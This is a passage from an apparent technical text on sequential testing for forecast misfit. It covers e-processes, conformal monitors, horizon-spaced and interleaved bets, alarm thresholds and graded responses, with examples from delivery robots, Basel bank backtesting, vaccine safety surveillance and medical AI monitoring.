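A conformal test of exchangeability uses only the ranks of the scores, so it cannot show whether the model predicted any dependence between them. Suppose roadworks last for several days, so a long round today makes a long round tomorrow more likely, and the robot's model accounts for this. The round lengths are not exchangeable, but bets against the model's one-step-ahead predictions are still fair.

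The model may also adapt from day to day, as long as it makes each forecast before the outcome is known. If its noise estimate is still converging, its forecast distributions are too wide, and a gambler can profit from this. The resulting alarm is correct and easier to interpret, because it means the forecast probabilities were wrong.

Such a test still needs outcomes that it has not already used. Suppose the robot's daily errors are independent and standard normal, as the model says, and every evening the gambler bets on the sum s of the next two errors. The sum has a variance of 2, so the ticket exp(0.5s − 0.25) has a mean of exactly 1. But almost every error counts in two tickets. If she multiplies the payouts as usual, her mean wealth after n tickets is

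exp(0.25(n − 1)),

which is 9.5 after ten tickets, although the model is right. The chance that her wealth ever reaches 20 is roughly 15%, instead of at most 5%.

If the world model gives a joint distribution for the whole future path, the operator can avoid this problem by testing only the prediction for the next step. Ville's inequality then applies again, and the operator does not have to discard any outcomes. But many forecasting systems give a separate forecast for each horizon, and an operator who relies on the long-range forecasts will want to test them directly.

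### Spacing forecasts one horizon apart

When forecasts are made h steps ahead, the operator can bet on every h-th forecast and ignore the rest. Each bet is then settled before the next one is placed, so multiplying the payouts is valid again. If the test uses the model's stated distributions, this restores the 5% guarantee under any dependence in the data.

The theorem for conformal martingales needs stronger assumptions, namely that the errors are independent and the scorer uses their true distribution. Under these assumptions, Han and colleagues prove that scores one horizon apart are independent, so the guarantee holds. The theorem does not cover a learning adapter, because its state carries information from one score to the next. It also does not cover the real streams, where dependence can last longer than one horizon.

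In those cases, spacing can only reduce the number of alarms. On the saved scores from the real streams, the textbook monitor raised an alarm in 63% of short samples of consecutive scores, but in only 3% of samples with the same number of scores taken 96 steps apart. In a live test, 11 of 45 runs still raised alarms. The live monitor's alarm rate per score fell by only 42%, or by 17% with delayed outcomes, so most of the drop in the number of alarms came from checking 96 times less often.

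Spacing also delays detection. If log wealth grows by 0.125 per ticket, an alarm takes about 24 tickets. With one ticket every 96 steps, that takes 2,304 steps, or 96 days of hourly data.

### Interleaved bets

Arnold and colleagues use all the forecasts by running h separate games. The monitor bets on forecasts 1, 1 + h, 1 + 2h and so on in the first game, on forecasts 2, 2 + h, 2 + 2h and so on in the second, and likewise in the rest. It reports the average wealth of the h games, which is an e-value on any date chosen in advance. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) uses the same average for forecasts of several quantities at once.

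The average is not an e-process when h is greater than 1, because most games have an open ticket whose outcome the operator can partly guess. In the two-day example, a very negative first error means the open ticket will probably lose money. An operator who stops that evening reports the game's wealth before the loss. Arnold and colleagues prove that the average still has a mean of at most 1 if, after deciding to stop, the operator waits another h − 1 steps and counts the results of the tickets that were open.

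The results for Helgoland and Schwerin concern 24-hour forecasts, which do not have this problem. For longer horizons, two corrections restore the guarantee for a monitor that raises an alarm at a threshold. One changes the stopping rule, and the other changes the e-values. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* also describes both.

The first correction replaces each game's current wealth with its highest value so far. An alarm then requires the average of these values to reach 20 × e × ln h, where e is about 2.718, which keeps the false alarm probability at or below 5%.

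The second correction, from Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel, multiplies the average by the smallest payout any open ticket could still give, which produces a true e-process. The ticket exp(0.5s − 0.25) can pay almost nothing, so this correction would reduce the wealth to zero. The gambler can prevent that by holding back part of her money. If she stakes half each time, no ticket can reduce a game's wealth by more than half, and the uncorrected average has to reach 40.

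| Rule, for a false alarm probability of at most 5% | Wealth needed, h = 2 | h = 7 | h = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One game with spaced forecasts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average of each game's highest wealth | 38 | 106 | 248 |
| Average with a correction for open tickets, half the money staked | 40 | 40 | 40 |

For a forecast seven steps ahead, a rough calculation with the same growth rate of 0.125 gives about 24, 37 and 39 tickets per game. The third figure allows for the slower growth when the gambler stakes only half. Interleaving is therefore not necessarily faster than spacing, but its result depends less on where the series of bets begins. If the robot's model forecasts the length of the round one week ahead, every bet in a single spaced game would fall on the same weekday, and the game could miss a fault that occurs only on other days.

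### Testing the complete monitor

None of these theorems covers an adapting model with a conformal monitor on dependent data, so Han and Qu recommend a null-calibration control. In this control, engineers run the monitor exactly as they will deploy it, and for just as long, on data constructed to satisfy the null hypothesis, then publish the number of alarms.

The control has to include every part of the system. The monitor seemed sound when tested alone on random scores. Adding the adapter exposed the problem with the noise estimate, and a later control with overlapping targets exposed another problem. A standard test for dependence cannot replace this control. When Han and colleagues started the noise estimate at its true value, the test found dependence in 58 of 60 runs, but only 2 of the 60 raised an alarm.

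The synthetic data should also resemble the data in deployment. With heavy-tailed noise and fresh targets, the learning adapter set off the textbook monitor in 11 of 60 runs, compared with 1 or 2 with normal noise. When the noise grew and shrank in a regular cycle, a scorer that assumed constant noise set off the monitor in all 60 runs. The forecasts in that test were right, and only the size of the errors varied. Engineers have to decide whether such variation belongs in the null hypothesis and, if it does, use a monitor that allows for it.

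Another option is to make a control from real data. Han and colleagues shuffled the frozen networks' errors across each whole run and fed the shuffled errors to the complete system. The number of runs with an alarm fell from all 45 to 5, or to 8 with delayed outcomes. Both counts still exceed the 2.25 that a 5% guarantee would allow on average. Shuffling removes both dependence and real changes, so the comparison cannot show which caused the original alarms.

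A control estimates the false alarm probability but does not restore the guarantee from Ville's inequality, and the estimate may be imprecise. If 60 independent runs produce no alarms, the 95% upper confidence limit on that probability is 4.9%. One alarm in 60 raises the limit to 7.7%. To show with the same confidence that the probability is below 1%, engineers would need about 300 runs without an alarm, each as long as the planned deployment.

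## Setting an alarm budget and responding to alarms

A monitor that keeps its false alarm probability at 5% can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a company deploys 1,000 delivery robots, each with its own world model, and 1% of the models develop a real misfit. A monitor with 90% power detects nine of these ten misfits, but it also raises about 50 false alarms among the 990 sound models. Only nine of the roughly 59 alarms, or 15%, are correct. Even with 100% power, that share would rise only to 17%.

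The base rate (the share of deployments with a real misfit) and the false alarm probability α matter much more. The table gives the share of alarms that are right when the power is 90%.

| Deployments with a real misfit | α = 5% | α = 1% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

A lower α delays the alarm. When the bet is on the correct shift of 0.5, lowering α from 5% to 0.1% raises the threshold from 20 to 1,000 and the average wait from 24 to 55 days.

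The operator can also let the bet continue after an alarm. If the bet is a likelihood ratio for the misfit that actually occurs, the gambler's wealth multiplies the odds that the model is wrong. With a base rate of 1%, these odds start at 1 to 99. At a wealth of 20 they are 20 to 99, which is a probability of 17%. At a wealth of 1,000 the probability is 91%.

### From costs to thresholds

To choose α, the operator can compare the cost of a false alarm, F, with the cost of each day of undetected misfit, H. Let π be the base rate and D the growth rate of the bet. If misfits are present from the start, the average wait is about ln(1/α)/D, so the expected cost per deployment is

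(1 − π) α F + π H ln(1/α) / D.

This is smallest when the alarm threshold is

1/α = ((1 − π)/π) × D × F/H.

For a shift of 0.5, D is 0.125. If the base rate is 1% and a false alarm is as bad as 20 days of undetected misfit, the threshold is about 250, which corresponds to an α of 0.4%. With a base rate of 10%, the threshold falls to about 22.

At the best threshold, the share of alarms that are correct depends only on the growth rate and on how much harm false alarms and misfit do. It is 71% in both of these cases. The share drops to 20% if a false alarm does as much harm as two days of misfit, so a monitor whose alarms are mostly false may be well designed if each false alarm does little harm.

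For a change detector, the same trade-off gives an average run length (ARL) of

A = D × F / (ρH),

where ρ is the chance per day that a misfit begins. With one misfit every 1,000 days and a false alarm that costs 20 days of misfit, A is 2,500 days.

Engineers rarely know the base rate well. If they underestimate it tenfold, the threshold is ten times too high, which delays the alarm by about 18 days in this example. If they overestimate it tenfold, they allow ten times as many false alarms.

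### Alarm fatigue

False alarms can lead to needless inspections, and people who receive many alarms may also respond to them more slowly. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms from patient monitors at three Swedish hospitals and interviewed the staff. On average, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds in the urban and academic departments and every two minutes in the rural one. The median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones.

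Confirmation times rose with the number of alarms per hour. An increase of 128 alarms per hour was associated with a one-second longer confirmation time for high-severity alarms, while an increase of only 4.8 was associated with the same delay for low-severity alarms. If these relationships are linear, an alarm every 30 seconds adds about 1 second to the response to a high-severity alarm and 25 seconds to the response to a low-severity one. The alarms may not have caused all of this delay, because busy hours also bring more patients.

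Staff can also stop listening to alarms altogether. The scoping review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* reports that more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms. An operator who silences a monitor loses all of its power to detect a poor fit, so a threshold whose false alarm rate looks acceptable on paper may be too low in practice.

### Graded responses

Different responses to an alarm cause different losses when they are needless, so they should have different thresholds. The next table applies the threshold formula to five responses, with a base rate of 1% and a shift of 0.5. The losses are invented for illustration, and each is measured in days of the harm that the response would prevent.

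| Response | Cost if needless | Wealth needed | Sound models affected | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the evidence | 0.2 days | 2.5 | at most 40% | 7 days |
| Investigate | 1 day | 12 | at most 8% | 20 days |
| Widen the model's uncertainty | 3 days | 37 | at most 2.7% | 29 days |
| Fall back to a simpler system | 10 days | 124 | at most 0.8% | 39 days |
| Stop the robot | 50 days | 619 | at most 0.16% | 51 days |

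The calculation treats each response as if it were the only one. In practice, an investigation may resolve the alarm before the wealth reaches the higher thresholds. All five thresholds can use the same e-process, and adding a low threshold for logging does not change the probability that a false alarm stops the robot.

Less disruptive responses are often easier to reverse too, so a mistaken one does less harm. If engineers only widen the delivery windows, the robot keeps making rounds, and the new outcomes either confirm the alarm or weaken the evidence for it. This works only if the monitor keeps betting against the original forecasts. If engineers stop the robot, it produces no more outcomes, and they have to find another way to check whether the alarm was false.

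A response can be unsafe to automate even if it uses few resources and is reversible. Automatic increases in uncertainty caused most of the adapter failures described in the last section. Engineers should therefore test each response together with the monitor, and check that the fallback system works under the conditions likely to trigger it.

### Restarting the monitor

When an investigation finds nothing wrong, the operator may reset the gambler's wealth to one unit and keep the threshold at 20, which gives the monitor another 5% chance of a false alarm. If resets happen only after alarms, the added risk is small, because a sound model has at most a 0.25% chance of setting off two alarms. A second alarm is therefore a reason to doubt the investigation or to check whether dependence between the errors has broken the guarantee.

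Scheduled resets are much riskier. If the test resets every month at the 5% level, a sound model can have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Resets also discard evidence of small misfits. A bias of 0.2 adds only about 0.6 to log wealth in a 30-day month, while an alarm needs 3.0.

The operator can keep the yearly risk at 5% by dividing it equally among the twelve months, which raises the threshold to 240. Detecting a shift of 0.5 then takes about 44 days, longer than the month between resets. If the resets have no planned end, the operator can use the shrinking Bonferroni levels from the first section, which raise the threshold to 3,120 by the twelfth month.

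Stating an acceptable false alarm frequency avoids this problem. Suppose the company has 1,000 robots and its technicians can make five needless inspections a month. That allows one false alarm per 6,000 robot-days. A Shiryaev–Roberts detector with a threshold of 6,000 on each robot keeps the average false alarm rate within this limit, even if the technicians restart it after every alarm. If each robot has several checks, they have to share this budget.

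### Testing a retrained model

After confirming a misfit, engineers will usually retrain the model. The retrained model is a new null hypothesis, and the wealth from the old test is evidence only against the old model's forecasts, so the gambler starts again with one unit.

She also needs outcomes that the engineers did not use for fitting. If they correct the forecasts by the average error of the last 25 days, the corrected errors for those days average zero, whether or not the correction will work next month. A bet on a shift of 0.5 would therefore lose 96% of its money over those 25 days. Engineers who try several retrained versions and keep the one that best fits recent outcomes need fresh data for the same reason.

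A few days without an alarm after retraining are weak evidence that the repair worked. In the earlier worked example, the monitor needed about 38 days to detect a shift of 0.5 in 80% of runs. For positive evidence, an operator can reverse the test while the retrained model runs in the background. The null hypothesis is then that the bias is still at least 0.5, and the gambler bets that it is zero. If the repair worked, her wealth reaches 20 after about 24 days. If the bias is still at least 0.5, the chance that her wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

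The gambler can keep her wealth through routine model updates because each bet concerns only the next forecast. She then tests the claim that every forecast was right, whichever version made it, and a single 5% false alarm budget covers all the versions. Frequent updates can still hide slow drift from this test, so the operator also needs a frozen copy of the model.

### Traffic lights for bank models

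Bank supervisors have long used graded responses to possible misfit. Every day, a bank that uses its own model to calculate its capital requirement must forecast its value-at-risk, the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss counts as an exception. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, sorts banks into three zones by their number of exceptions over 250 trading days, or about a year.

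| Zone | Exceptions | Correct model | Losses exceed forecast on 2% of days | On 3% of days | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 1.70–1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 2.00 |

The percentages are the chances of landing in each zone if exceptions are independent. The Basel Committee rejected a single threshold because none keeps both kinds of error low. With a cut-off of five exceptions, a correct model fails 10.8% of the time. With a cut-off of seven, it fails 1.4% of the time, but a model that produces exceptions at three times the intended rate passes 37.5% of the time.

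The zones need different responses because of base rates. If 1% of banks had a model with exceptions on 3% of days and the rest had correct models, only about 8% of the banks outside the green zone would have a faulty model, compared with about 90% of those in the red zone.

A higher multiplier works like a larger loss forecast, because the bank must hold more capital for the same stated risk. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that losses exceed the forecast on 2% of days instead of 1%. If losses are normally distributed, correcting this would require a forecast about 13% larger, and the multiplier rises by the same proportion, from 1.50 to 1.70.

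The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets out other responses. Banks must document and explain every exception, and a day with missing data counts as one, so losing data cannot improve a bank's record. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in 12 months must switch to a standardised calculation. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier or may forbid the model. A desk can also lose permission to use its model if it fails a test of how well the model explains the desk's daily profits and losses. To regain permission, the desk must pass that test again and have kept its exceptions within the limit for the past 12 months.

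The error rates apply to a single 250-day period. Over ten separate years, a correct model has about a 68% chance of leaving the green zone at least once, and the chance is higher if a supervisor checks the past year's count every day.

### Betting against a bank's forecasts

Counting exceptions also ignores how large the losses were. Basel rules now base capital on the expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst days, here the worst 2.5%. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022), in *E-backtesting*, test these forecasts with an e-process. On each day, the basic ticket pays

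X = max(loss − V, 0) / (0.025 × (S − V)),

where V is the forecast value-at-risk at the 97.5% level and S is the forecast expected shortfall. If V is right and S is not too low, the average payout is at most 1, whatever the distribution of losses. The supervisor stakes a fraction λ of the wealth, chosen from past data, so each day multiplies the wealth by 1 − λ + λX.

Suppose a bank reports V as 10 million and S as 12 million, and λ is 0.01. A day with a loss below 10 million multiplies the wealth by 0.99. A loss of 11 million multiplies it by 1.19, and a loss of 14 million by 1.79. Overly cautious forecasts shrink the wealth, which suits a supervisor who worries only about underestimated risk.

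Wang and colleagues report that most earlier tests of expected shortfall work only for a fixed sample size. The preprint *On E-Backtesting* (2026) adds that many of these tests rely on restrictive assumptions or reach their stated error level only in large samples. It also studies how to choose λ, which affects the speed of detection.

Ruodu Wang describes an application of the method to daily returns of the NASDAQ Composite, an American share index, from 2005 to 2021. The test rejected forecasts that assumed normally distributed shocks within months of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Forecasts that allowed for heavier tails lasted longer but were eventually rejected too. A forecast deliberately set 10% above the best of these was never rejected. The comparison covers only one index and one major banking crisis.

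Wang suggests green, yellow, orange and red zones, and the NASDAQ analysis marks wealth levels of 2, 5 and 10. By Ville's inequality, a correct model has at most a 50%, 20% and 10% chance, respectively, of ever reaching these levels. They suit early warnings but are too low for severe penalties. To match the 0.03% error rate of the Basel red zone, the supervisor would need a wealth threshold of about 3,300, although the guarantee would then cover the whole run instead of a single year.

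### Vaccine safety surveillance

Health authorities face a similar problem when they look for rare side effects of a new vaccine. In the United States, researchers at the Vaccine Safety Datalink compare the number of cases of an illness after vaccination with the number expected from past rates or a comparison group. They repeat the analysis as new records arrive, often every week.

Many of these analyses use the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). Wald's original test requires the designer to specify the increase in risk in advance. MaxSPRT instead uses the increase that best fits the data so far. If O is the number of observed cases and E the number expected, the usual version for rare events computes

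O ln(O/E) − (O − E)

when O is larger than E, and 0 otherwise. With 20 cases where 10 were expected, the result is 3.9, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 48.

This ratio relies on hindsight, so it is not a fair bet and Ville's inequality does not apply. Analysts instead simulate many surveillance periods without any added risk and find the critical value that only 5% of them ever exceed. They have to set the number of looks and the expected number of cases in advance.

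*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports the Datalink's record over three years. The system covered 9.2 million people a year in eight health care organisations and monitored five vaccines, each for five to seven outcomes. It produced ten signals. One led to a change in national vaccination policy, and investigators found the other nine spurious.

Chance alone probably explains few of these nine. If each of the 25 to 35 comparisons had a 5% false alarm probability, we would expect fewer than two false signals. Yih and colleagues also list other possible causes, including inaccurate background rates, changes in how doctors recorded illnesses, unsuitable comparison groups and other differences between the people compared. A sequential test cannot correct such errors, because they make its null hypothesis false even when the vaccine is safe.

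Changes in recorded rates over time can also hide a real risk. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of the method on an older whooping cough vaccine that researchers expected to cause more seizures than its replacement. The data seemed to show the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had changed substantially over time, most likely because data collection had improved.

Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) measured the size of this problem in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, using influenza vaccinations from the 2009–2010 season and 93 outcomes that the vaccine should not affect, such as a bruised toe. Any signal for these negative controls would be a false alarm. They checked the data once a month for nine months, with a target false alarm probability of 5%.

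| Correction | Comparison with past rates | Comparison within the same people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration on negative controls | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

The calibration used negative controls to estimate how far results typically deviate when there is no effect, and adjusted the critical value to allow for deviations of that size. In simulations with systematic error, calibration made the test miss more real effects. It also assumes that the errors in the negative controls resemble the error in the comparison of interest. Comparing people with themselves at other times removed most of the problem without any calibration.

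A signal in these systems therefore starts an investigation. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by employees of the vaccine maker Pfizer, describes a system that first indicated a fivefold risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a shingles vaccine, but the increase did not persist as surveillance continued. It also reports that the Datalink found an increased risk of seizures after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella, which led to separate injections. Of the 18 studies reviewed, 61% used some form of MaxSPRT and a third followed up signals with a stronger study design.

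The alarm budget has to allow for the staff and time that follow-up takes. In a pilot project on British primary care records, reviewers closed more than 400 of about 500 statistical signals at the first stage of validation, according to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*. Waiting for complete records also adds delay, and Gandhi and colleagues cite studies that postponed their analysis by 12 weeks for this reason. Testing sooner can undermine the error calculation because, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out, standard methods assume that data used in earlier tests will not change.

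### Surveillance plans for medical AI

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment. It describes current monitoring as often manual and sporadic, so clinicians may notice a decline in a tool's performance only after it has harmed patients.

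In one proposed sequence, a hospital first tests whether its data have changed. If they have, it tests whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful tolerance. Staff then identify the affected groups of patients, collect true outcomes for them and recalibrate the model.

A hospital that runs the performance test only after the data test finds a change can miss a decline that the data test doesn't detect. Dolin and colleagues recommend sequential looks where outcomes are scarce, but the tests they tabulate, such as the t-test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, suit a single comparison, not monthly repetition.
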